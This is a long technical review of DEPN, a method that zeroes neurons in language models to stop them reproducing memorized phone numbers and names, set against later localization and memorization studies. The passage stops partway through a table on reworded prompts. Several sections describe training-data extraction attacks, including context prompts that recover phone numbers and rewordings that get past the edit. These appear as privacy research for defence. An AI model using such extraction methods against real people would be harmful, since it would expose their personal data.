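# DEPN: finding and switching off the neurons that leak private data in language models

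## Memorized private data and how leakage is measured

DEPN (for "detect and edit privacy neurons") is a method for removing memorized personal data from a trained language model. It scores neurons, the small units inside the network, by how much each contributes to reproducing a given name, phone number or sentence, and then holds the highest-scoring ones at zero. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) published it in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. Most of the seven researchers, including the senior author Deyi Xiong, work at Tianjin University. Two were at ByteDance, one of them also at Tsinghua University, and a joint Tianjin University–ByteDance project paid for part of the research.

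### How a phone number ends up in a model

Given some context, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could fill the next position or a blank. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, to make the tokens that occur in the training text more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as spelling, grammar and common facts. But training does not distinguish useful facts from private data, so if the text contains "My phone number is" followed by ten particular digits, the same adjustments make those digits more probable after those words.

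For a private string $Y = y_1, \ldots, y_n$ in a context $X$, Wu and colleagues write the probability of a leak as a product over the tokens:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid X)$$

If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token, a model that has learned only the format of phone numbers gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, and the whole number a probability of about one in ten billion. If the probability of each correct digit rises to 0.9, the model produces the whole number about 35 percent of the time.

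In this literature, memorization is a model's ability to reproduce strings from its training data when given their context. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test. Researchers split a passage of training text in two, give the model the first part, have it pick the most probable token at each step, and check whether the output matches the second part exactly. In the best-known early case, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) cites this case and later work linking memorization to duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts.

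Much of that evidence is observational, which makes it hard to establish causes. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, ran a controlled experiment in which they inserted synthetic biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each text between 0 and 256 times. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a string occurs relative to the rest of the corpus. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. Models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while texts confined to the last quarter were the easiest to extract. With 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing personal detail with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of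 the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

### How much personal data comes out

Newer models also leak many phone numbers. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 phone numbers from web pages in the Pile, a large open training corpus, and prompted several models with the 200 tokens that preceded each number. Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model from 2024, completed 388 of them correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B completed 285. The older GPT-J, which is known to have been trained on the Pile, completed 495. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has confirmed training on these pages, but hundreds of correct phone numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

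Correct completions could also come from the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested multilingual models with fully public training data in 32 languages. Their largest model completed 118 phone numbers, or 0.23 percent, and only where the prompt overlapped heavily with the answer. Often the page listed a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they restricted the test to prompts without such cues, recovery fell to nearly zero. This is a serious objection to raw leak counts, but it probably doesn't invalidate them. When Nazare and colleagues reworded their English prompts, leaks of email addresses and Twitter handles dropped to roughly a quarter or a third of their earlier level, and rewording should have little effect on a model that is only guessing an address from a person's name.

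*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) verified by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile. Pythia-6.9b, an open research model from 2023, repeated 13.6 percent of them exactly, a rate that falls between the results above. For phone numbers alone the rate was 3 to 5 percent, which works out to six out of 142.

All of these tests use prompts copied from the training data, which an ordinary user does not have, so they measure what a well-informed attacker could get. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared copied prompts with natural sentences for training text in general. The longest stretch a model shared with its training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens after copied prompts and 13 to 18 after natural sentences.

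Some chatbot leaks do not come from memorization. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked ChatGPT for his own number and got a real but outdated one, apparently from a PDF of an old public-records request. If the chatbot looked the number up, no change to the model's neurons would have prevented the leak.

### Where a developer can act

A developer can clean the data before training, change the training itself, or change the finished model.

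Cleaning means deleting or masking personal details. On a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens this comes down to pattern matching, since models that recognize personal data in context run too slowly, and patterns make mistakes. Subramani and colleagues improved on the existing detectors, and theirs still flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as US phone numbers, of which they estimate about 278,000 were real. (The largest signed 32-bit integer, 2147483647, happens to start with a Dallas area code.)

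Differential privacy training limits how much any single example can influence the model. At each step the optimizer computes a gradient $g_i$ for every example $i$ in a batch of $B$, meaning the direction in which the parameters would have to move to fit that example better. It shrinks any gradient longer than a cap $C$, and adds random noise before averaging:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

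The noise, whose size is set by $\sigma$, hides contributions as small as one example's. Someone who inspects the finished model therefore cannot tell with much confidence whether a given example was in the data. This guarantee is provable, and the other approaches have no provable guarantee. The guarantee is weaker for a number that appears in many different emails, because the cap applies to each example separately. Training also takes longer, and the model predicts less well. In 2022, Xiong's group had worked on an adaptive variant of this approach that adds more noise where a passage is more likely to be private.

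Both of these come too late if the leak surfaces after training. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized one phone number and keeps printing it. Removing the number from the data then means retraining the model. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) rules this out for large models because of the expense. Filtering the model's output avoids that expense but leaves the number in the parameters, where a differently worded prompt or anyone with a copy of the model may still extract it. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which they can invoke long after a model has been released. These problems make it attractive to alter the finished model directly. One way is to train it further so that it forgets the data, but this can also be expensive. DEPN makes a more local change, based on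 an idea about where the network stores a memory.

### Feed-forward neurons and "knowledge neurons"

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block takes a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{in}$, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $f$. This gives a longer list of numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the activations. A second matrix turns them into the output $h$. Leaving out constant terms:

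$$a = f(x W_{in}), \qquad h = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is row $k$ of the second matrix. It is the same for every input, and only the activation $a_k$ changes. In DEPN, a neuron is one of these activations, and it affects the block's output only by scaling $v_k$. Setting it to zero removes the term $a_k v_k$ from the sum for every text the model processes, private or not, so the edit is harmless only if the model makes little other use of $v_k$.

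BERT-base, the model Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Each neuron scales a vector with 768 entries.

In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed viewing the feed-forward block as a memory. In this view, the first matrix holds keys that each respond to some pattern in the text, and the vectors $v_k$ are stored values that each push the prediction toward certain words. Dai and colleagues applied this idea to individual facts in 2022. They gave BERT sentences with the answer blanked out, such as "The capital of France is ___", scored every neuron by its contribution to the right answer, and called the top scorers "knowledge neurons". Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

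DEPN applies the idea to private data, with a scoring formula adapted to strings of several tokens. Wu and colleagues "speculate" that private information sits in specific neurons, as facts seem to. A network could well store the two differently, because a capital city appears in thousands of documents and in many wordings, whereas a phone number may occur in a handful of near-identical email signatures.

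### The Enron emails and BERT

To test a method like this, researchers need real private data that they may lawfully use. The standard source is the Enron corpus, which contains over 500,000 emails from 158 users, mostly employees of the energy company Enron. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made the emails public during its investigation of the firm. They contain many real names and numbers, and larger training sets now include them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a demonstration in which GPT-J, whose training data includes the emails, produced 374 distinct addresses that appear in them when given 5,000 prompts containing only an empty email header.

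Wu and colleagues took a BERT model that had never been trained on these emails and trained it on them for 20 passes, holding back 5 percent for validation. Because repetition strongly increases memorization, 20 passes over a fairly small corpus should produce much stronger memorization than a single pass over the web would.

BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a chatbot continues a text from left to right. The test for a leaked name is therefore a sentence such as "___ is a senior writer at ESPN.com", with the name masked. The measurements below show how highly the model ranks the true answer for a blank, not whether a generative model would print the same string unprompted.

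### Exposure, mean reciprocal rank and perplexity

Wu and colleagues use a different measure for each kind of private data. For phone numbers it is exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. Take the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all candidates the secret could have been, sort them by how probable the model finds them, and note the rank of the true secret $c$:

$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{Rank}(c)$$

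Exposure is measured in bits. If the true phone number ranks 16th among $2^{20}$ candidates (about a million), its exposure is 20 − 4 = 16 bits. The maximum is 20 bits, at rank 1. Exposure falls by one bit each time the rank doubles, so a number ranked 32nd has 15 bits. A model that ranked the candidates at random would average about 1.4 bits, and Wu and colleagues measured 1.58 for the BERT model that had not been trained on Enron. They count a phone number as memorized if its exposure is above 15 bits.

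Exposure is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a secret can still be quite exposed after a drop that looks large. At 10 bits, the number in the example would rank about 1,000th in a million, and an attacker who can check guesses would need only about a thousand of them.

Names are harder to enumerate, so for these the measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For a name made of tokens $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and a surrounding context $Q$, it averages one divided by the rank the model gives each correct token:

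$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{Rank}(e_i \mid Q)}$$

A two-token name whose tokens rank 1st and 4th scores (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The maximum score is 1, when the model ranks every token first, but the paper's results include MRR values as high as 1.21. Adding up the reciprocal ranks without dividing by $n$ would produce such values, but Wu and colleagues do not mention doing so. Their name scores are safer for comparing models than for judging how exposed any name is.

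For whole sentences they use perplexity, which in its standard form is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid X)\right)$$

where, for BERT, the $y_i$ are the masked tokens and $X$ is the text around them. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Perplexity does two jobs in the DEPN experiments, and they pull in opposite directions. On the held-back emails a low value is good, because it means the model still predicts ordinary text well. On one private sentence an unusually low value suggests memorization, so a successful edit should raise it. But damage to the model raises it too, and a higher perplexity on the private sentences counts as forgetting only if the perplexity on the held-back emails has stayed about where it was.

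## How DEPN finds privacy neurons, and whether they are the right ones

DEPN gives each neuron in the model an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributes to producing a given string. The $z$ neurons with the highest scores are that string's privacy neurons, and the developer chooses $z$. Wu and colleagues used 200 of BERT-base's 36,864 neurons for a batch of 20 phone numbers. Because DEPN always selects the top $z$ neurons, it identifies privacy neurons even for a string that the model has never seen.

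DEPN's score measures how much a neuron contributes to producing a private string, which doesn't establish that the neuron stores that string and little else. Suppose a neuron helps the model produce digits after "call me at". It would contribute to every phone number in the Enron emails without storing any of them. Zeroing it would make all those numbers harder to extract, but would probably also make the model worse at handling harmless text with digits in it. A neuron that stored just one number would be a much better target. Experiments are needed to find out whether the highest-scoring neurons also store anything in particular.

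### The attribution score

The knowledge-neuron method scores neurons by their effect on a single token, whereas a name or phone number usually has several. Wu and colleagues therefore start from the probability of the whole string, the product of its token probabilities, and treat it as a function $P(a)$ of one neuron's activation $a$. Let $\beta$ be the value the neuron actually takes when the model reads the context. The detector raises $a$ from zero to $\beta$ in $m = 20$ equal steps, computes the slope $P'$ at each step, and adds up the slopes:

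$$\text{Att} = \frac{\beta}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{j}{m}\beta\right)$$

This technique is called integrated gradients. Each term is a slope times the length of a step, so the sum approximates the total rise in probability, $P(\beta) - P(0)$. (The integral that precedes this sum in the paper has a stray factor of $\beta$.) The slope at $\beta$ alone would be a poor guide, because if the neuron has already pushed the probability close to 1, the curve is nearly flat there and an important neuron would seem unimportant.

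The next equation in the paper differs from this one. By the product rule, the slope of $P$ is $P$ itself times the sum of $p_i'/p_i$ over the tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Wu and colleagues make this substitution but drop the $P$ in front:

$$\text{Att} = \frac{\beta}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i'\!\left(\tfrac{j}{m}\beta\right)}{p_i\!\left(\tfrac{j}{m}\beta\right)}$$

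Since $p_i'/p_i$ is the slope of $\ln p_i$, the score now estimates the rise in log-probability, $\ln P(\beta) - \ln P(0)$. The paper presents the two formulas as equal, which they are not, but the second suits strings of several tokens better. If the model does no better than chance on a ten-digit number, $P$ is tiny, and multiplying by it makes the slopes at that step negligible, however much the neuron helps with individual digits. With logarithms, each token adds its own term regardless of the other tokens' probabilities. But a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 then counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, though only the latter makes a leak likely.

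A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a neuron with the value $\beta = 2$ and a string of two tokens, with probabilities $p_1 = \sigma(a - 1)$ and $p_2 = \sigma(0.5a)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. The slopes of the two log-probabilities are $\sigma(1 - a)$ and $0.5\,\sigma(-0.5a)$. With four steps instead of twenty:

| Activation $a$ | Slope for token 1 | Slope for token 2 | Sum |
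|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.219 | 0.841 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.689 |
| 1.5 | 0.378 | 0.160 | 0.538 |
| 2.0 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.403 |

The sums total 2.47, and multiplying by the step length of 0.5 gives a score of about 1.24. The actual change in log-probability is 1.38, as the string's probability rises from 0.134 to 0.534. The score underestimates this change because the slope keeps falling and each step uses the slope at its far end. With twenty steps, the score would be 1.35.

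When only one neuron's activation varies, its score approximates the drop in log-probability from setting that neuron to zero. One could measure this drop directly, but BERT-base would need 36,864 runs for every string, one for each neuron. Raising all the activations in a layer together takes less computation, because one gradient calculation gives the slopes for every neuron in the layer. With 12 layers and 20 steps, this variant needs 240 calculations. The scores in a layer then add up to the effect of removing all the layer's activations, but an individual score need not match the effect of removing its neuron alone.

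An appendix to *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the same lab, gives a third formula, which adds up the slopes of the token probabilities without dividing by $p_i$. For the neuron above, the exact change is 0.40 in the probability of the string, 1.38 in its logarithm and 0.69 under the third formula. The three formulas can rank neurons differently, and neither paper mentions the discrepancy, so anyone reproducing the method should check which one the code computes.

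### Voting on a batch

To protect many strings at once, DEPN scores every neuron for every string. It then counts the strings for which each neuron scores highly enough, and sets the $z$ neurons with the highest counts to zero. The 2023 paper does not specify the score required. Wu, Dong and colleagues later gave typical thresholds: a neuron must score more than 10 percent of a string's top score to count for that string, and must count for more than half of the strings to qualify.

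These thresholds differ from those recommended for the released code. Multiplying 10 percent by 50 percent gives 0.05, but in the code's instructions, available as Ecosyste.ms' *DEPN for BERT* (2023), the developers recommend two ratios whose product is about 0.005. This may be because the instructions are for BERT, while the later paper uses GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The developers also suggest sampling 20 to 200 private strings because, they say, neurons found from too few are unrepresentative.

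Under the later thresholds, a neuron that stored one person's phone number and did nothing else would get one vote out of 20 and would not be selected, while a neuron that helps with phone numbers in general could get all 20. For a batch, DEPN therefore tends to find neurons that contribute to many private strings, even if others exist that store a single one.

### What the DEPN experiments show

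Wu and colleagues ran the detector on BERT-base after different numbers of passes through the Enron emails. After one pass, about 40 percent of the privacy neurons were in the top layer. The share in the deep layers rose to 60 percent by the third pass and 80 percent by the sixth, and had barely changed by the ninth. Most of them ended up in the last three layers, 10 to 12. They conclude that privacy neurons gather as memorization deepens, which would make them easier to remove.

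The scoring method may explain part of this concentration in the last layers. Neurons there act on the prediction almost directly, so a score based on the prediction will tend to favor them whatever the text. That doesn't obviously explain why the concentration grows with training. But the model was learning all of the emails at the same time, private or not, so the growth may not be specific to private data. Wu and colleagues don't report the same curve for ordinary sentences.

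The comparison of selection methods is better evidence. The researchers zeroed the same number of neurons with each method and measured the phone numbers' average exposure, which started at 15.54 bits. It fell to 9.78 bits with DEPN's detector, 10.75 with knowledge-neuron scoring, and 12.48 with random selection. Knowledge-neuron scoring is computed one token at a time, so its smaller effect supports scoring the whole string.

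Switching off random neurons had an oddly large effect, though. It produced a drop of 3.06 bits, slightly more than half the 5.76 bits from switching off the neurons the detector chose. The random neurons pushed a typical number about 8 times further down the list of candidates, compared with about 54 times for the detector's choice. Apparently many kinds of disturbance will lower the rank of a memorized number. The detector accounts for the remaining 2.7 bits, but the paper reports only one figure per method and doesn't show how much the result varies between random choices.

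In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not establish that the chosen component was necessary, or the best one to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch used alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, optimal edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a targeted change in behavior is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behavior.

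This is less damaging to DEPN than it might seem, because an optimized edit can compensate for a bad location, whereas zeroing a neuron leaves nothing to optimize. DEPN's result therefore depends on which neurons it chooses, and the gap between 9.78 and 12.48 bits is decent evidence that those neurons contribute more than average. It is much weaker evidence that they store the numbers, since a neuron shared across phone numbers would produce the same gap.

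### Planting a memory and looking for it

A direct test of localization needs a memory whose location is known in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made such memories. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, which their models could not have met in training. For each sentence they picked 1 percent of a model's feed-forward output vectors at random and trained only those, with everything else frozen, until the model knew the sentence by heart. Each vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a good method should find. They then let each method name 1 percent of the neurons in every layer, and counted the percentage of planted neurons among them:

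| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Zeroing neurons one by one | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Size of activation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients, the technique behind DEPN's detector, did far better than chance in GPT-2 but still missed four fifths of the planted neurons. In GPT-2 XL it missed about 96 percent. Zeroing neurons directly did about equally well, so the gradient approximation is probably not the cause. The more likely problem is scoring neurons one at a time. If two neurons are redundant, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores even though removing both would erase the memory.

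The learned mask avoids this. It gives every neuron a number between 0 and 1 and trains only these numbers, not the model's weights. The goal is to turn off as many neurons as possible while the model still recites the sentence, and the method selects the neurons that stay on. Training adjusts all the numbers together, and Chang and colleagues credit this for the mask's advantage.

Some of Chang and colleagues' results are more favorable to DEPN. When they planted each sentence in only 0.1 percent of the vectors and had each method select 0.1 percent, integrated gradients recovered 53.5 percent in GPT-2, which has as many feed-forward neurons as BERT-base. This was close to the mask's 56.4 percent. In GPT-2 XL, however, the figures were 13.8 and 47.5 percent, so integrated gradients seems to fall behind in larger models. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some trained vectors may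 not help the model produce the sentence, and a method would be right to leave out the neurons for those vectors.

Their other benchmark uses passages that models memorized in ordinary training, 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including a few with contact details. Here nobody knows the right neurons. Chang and colleagues instead zeroed the neurons a method had found for one passage, and checked how well the model still predicted that passage and all the others. With 0.5 percent of neurons zeroed in each layer except the lowest, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

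| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, others | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients erased less of the target passage than the mask did, but it also did less damage to the other passages. In Pythia 6.9B, the target lost about seven times as much accuracy as the other passages with integrated gradients, compared with four times as much with the mask. So the technique finds neurons that matter much more for one passage than for the rest. Chang and colleagues ran it on each passage separately, without the vote that DEPN uses, which favors shared neurons.

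The other passages damaged were often similar to the one being erased. When Chang and colleagues used the mask's neurons to erase one mailing address from GPT-2 XL, the model also got substantially worse at other addresses, and quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Either the mask failed to isolate the right neurons, or the model uses the same neurons for related strings, in which case no method could isolate the neurons for one string alone. Chang and colleagues leave this open. The question matters a great deal for private data because one person's address resembles another's.

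### Neurons for a category of data

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, applied learned masks directly to private data. Their mask works the other way round, by selecting neurons to switch off. They trained it to lower the model's probability of private tokens while preserving its predictions on ordinary text, with a penalty for each neuron switched off. They tested it on two GPT-Neo models, using the Enron emails and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which they tagged people, laws, dates and places.

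Two different sets of dates led to largely the same neurons, while the neurons found for dates and for persons overlapped much less. Chen and colleagues call this specificity, but the neurons are specific to a whole category of data. This fits the result for addresses in GPT-2 XL, and it suggests that much of what these methods find is used to produce dates or names in general. On the court judgments, Chen and colleagues had to switch off about 3.5 percent of the neurons to bring accuracy on private tokens close to zero, but accuracy on other text began to fall once more than 2 percent were off. By comparison, DEPN's 200 neurons are about 0.5 percent of those in BERT-base.

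Their neurons were mostly in the feed-forward blocks, as DEPN assumes, but spread almost evenly over the layers. Chang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL, using integrated gradients. Zeroing a fixed number of neurons erased a passage much better when they chose the neurons from across 47 layers than when they chose them all from one. The exception was a layer near the bottom, where zeroing harmed every passage. Neither result fits well with memorized data being stored in the last three layers, though BERT might differ from these models.

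### Where later work finds memories

Later studies still disagree about which layers are involved. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three Llama and Qwen models on synthetic English personal data and scored neurons by gradient attribution, as DEPN does. They again found most privacy neurons in the final layers. But in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced which parameter changes during training helped Pythia models learn particular passages, and found these changes mostly in the lower layers.

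Both can be right. Dong and colleagues also checked how early the private answer becomes readable inside Llama 3.1-8B, and found almost no trace of it before about layer 14, after which it grew stronger up to the last layer. Late neurons could then be turning an already retrieved answer into words, so zeroing them would make the answer harder to get out without removing it from wherever it came from. A comparison across languages also suggests this. With neurons located from English text, DEPN's edit lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 23.2 percent for English questions but by only 10.0 to 13.8 percent in five other languages. If those neurons stored the facts, the language of the question should matter less. Still, some neurons scored highly in all six languages, and switching those off had the largest effect.

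DEPN may also search too narrowly, since it scores only feed-forward neurons. Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia-1B from reciting a sample of memorized passages by zeroing a tiny share of its parameters, most of them in the attention blocks, with little effect on comparison passages. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) was enough to stop the recitation. One head cannot plausibly contain all those passages. It is more likely a part that the model needs to recite any memorized text, which would show that a component can be necessary for recalling a memory without storing it.

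The best evidence that single neurons can be specific comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, in which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond strongly and consistently to prompts about one entity. When they reversed the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripled its magnitude, the model's recall of facts about him fell to 12 percent of normal, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 99.6 percent. Of 200 popular people and places, 131 had a neuron with a similarly selective effect. Nearly all of the 200 candidate neurons were in the first six layers, far from where DEPN finds privacy neurons.

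So storage in the strong sense, or something close to it, occurs, though the effect was weaker in the six other models they tried. This finding probably doesn't help much with removing a phone number that rarely appears in the training data. Each of these neurons gives access to many facts about a famous entity, so suppressing one would make the model lose other facts about the person along with the number.

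Newer methods add checks that DEPN lacks. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that selects layers and then takes the five highest-scoring neurons in each, up to 25 in all. It keeps a neuron only if the memorized token is among the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector most promotes or suppresses. This rules out neurons with no direct connection to the token, but a neuron that promotes the digit 7, for example, may do so in many contexts.

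None of these checks can establish that a method has found the right place. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that judging one attribution method by the neurons another picks only measures whether the two agree. Like Chang and colleagues, they planted the memories themselves, putting synthetic people's phone numbers, email addresses and other details in chosen parameters of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Leading unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise about which parameters they changed, and attacks could recover the supposedly erased data. When given the true location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the data and withstood those attacks much better. However, the researchers had confined each group of people's data to its own 5 percent of the parameters, and ordinary training does nothing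 to keep one person's data apart from another's.

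## Setting the neurons to zero: leakage, performance and limits

Once the detector has selected the neurons, DEPN holds them at zero, which has the same effect as overwriting their output vectors $v_k$ with zeros. The edit needs no training, and for 200 neurons in BERT-base it disables 153,600 output weights out of roughly 110 million parameters. Even a detector that picks some wrong neurons could be useful if zeroing the selected neurons makes private strings much harder to extract and does little other damage.

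### The main experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the edit on 20 phone numbers, 20 names (found in 126 sentences) and 100 randomly chosen sentences from the Enron emails. They compared the edited model with the fine-tuned model it came from, a BERT that had never seen the emails, and a BERT fine-tuned with differential privacy. For the private sentences, a higher perplexity means less memorization.

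| | Never saw Enron | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DEPN | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, exposure in bits | 1.58 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.12 |
| Names, reported MRR | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Private sentences, perplexity | 10.05 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 8.82 |
| Held-back emails, perplexity | 25.23 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 5.43 |
| Time relative to fine-tuning | – | 100% | 2.4–4.6% | 181% |

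DEPN closes about 42 percent of the leakage gap between the fine-tuned model and the model that never saw the emails for phone numbers, and about 18 percent for both names and sentences. Differential privacy training closes 89 percent for phone numbers, 76 percent for names and 84 percent for sentences. It also covers all the training data, not just the strings a developer has listed, but it takes far longer and makes the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary emails.

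This scale may understate DEPN's effect on private sentences. A model that wasn't trained on the Enron emails predicts all of them poorly, so part of the gap is ordinary knowledge of how Enron employees wrote. A better reference would be a model fine-tuned on the emails without the private data. Wu and colleagues use the training time of such a model as their 100 percent, but they don't report how much it leaks. After the edit, the private sentences had a higher perplexity than the held-back emails (3.67 against 3.11), although the model that wasn't trained on the emails predicted the private sentences much better than the held-back ones. The edit may therefore have removed more of the memorized sentences than 18 percent suggests. This problem is smaller for phone numbers, since other emails reveal little about a number beyond a likely Houston area code.

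The edit leaves a typical phone number with an exposure of 9.78 bits. Converting that to a rank requires the number of candidates, which Wu and colleagues don't give, but one of their averages is 23.15 bits, which is only possible with at least 9.3 million. With 10 million candidates, the edit moves a typical number from about 180th place to about 11,000th. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who can check guesses would still have a short list to try. The comparison with random neurons showed that about half of the drop in exposure can be achieved without a detector.

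The average of 23.15 bits comes from an appendix and covers phone numbers that occur at least ten times in the training data. DEPN lowered it to 15.59 bits, still above the 15 bits at which Wu and colleagues count a number as memorized, so the numbers most in need of protection remained memorized after the edit. The 20 numbers in the main experiment started at an average of 15.74 bits, so most of them were only just above that threshold.

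The results for names are hard to interpret because the fine-tuned and edited models both have an MRR above 1, the formula's maximum. The paper also counts a name as memorized if its MRR is below 1.5, which is odd because every name meets that criterion under the formula. The 18 percent figure still holds if the scores are sums rather than averages and all the names have the same number of tokens. Either way, the fall from 1.21 to 1.15 is small.

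The only evidence that the edit does little damage is the model's perplexity on held-out Enron emails. The paper reports exactly 3.11 for all three edits, although different private data should lead to different neurons being switched off. Wu and colleagues did not test other kinds of text, factual questions or any practical task. Digits make up a small part of most emails, so a model could become much worse at handling numbers without much change in its average perplexity. Perplexity also does not measure whether the edit makes other people's data easier to extract, a problem the lab later named the privacy seesaw.

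Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, show that perplexity can miss unintended changes to a model. They used a different editing method to remove half of a set of 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorized. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 8.13 to 8.15, yet the model no longer reproduced 31 percent of the addresses they had meant to leave alone, though losing those addresses may do little harm.

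### More numbers, other prompts, larger models

DEPN works less well on larger batches. For 100 phone numbers, Wu and colleagues zeroed 500 neurons, and average exposure fell from 12.46 to 10.47 bits while perplexity on the held-back emails rose to 3.33. For 1,000 numbers, they zeroed 2,000 neurons, more than 5 percent of the total, but exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03 bits and perplexity rose to 3.81. The larger batches included many numbers that the model had barely memorized, which left less to remove. Even so, DEPN closed only about 4 percent of the gap between 8.32 bits and the 1.58 bits of the model that never saw the emails.

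The voting step may explain this, since it favors neurons that help with phone numbers in general. Zeroing such a neuron lowers the probability of both the true number and the other candidates, so the true number keeps roughly the same rank. The model also gets worse at ordinary text.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DEPN suits small numbers of leaks. A developer could split 1,000 phone numbers into 50 batches of 20, but zeroing 200 neurons for each batch could disable up to 10,000, over a quarter of the model's feed-forward neurons, depending on how many the batches shared. DEPN's speed advantage over fine-tuning also shrinks as the batch grows. The run on 1,000 numbers took 17.6 hours, compared with 0.76 hours for 20. If the 0.76-hour run is the one that took 2.4 percent of fine-tuning time in the main results, the run on 1,000 took more than half as long as fine-tuning.

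Rewording the prompt exposes a more serious weakness. Wu and colleagues took phone numbers that follow the words "Contact me at" in the training emails, and measured exposure with six prompts before and after the edit:

| Prompt | Before | After | Drop in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 |
| Contact me at : | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 |
| Contact me: | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 |
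| Call me at | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 |

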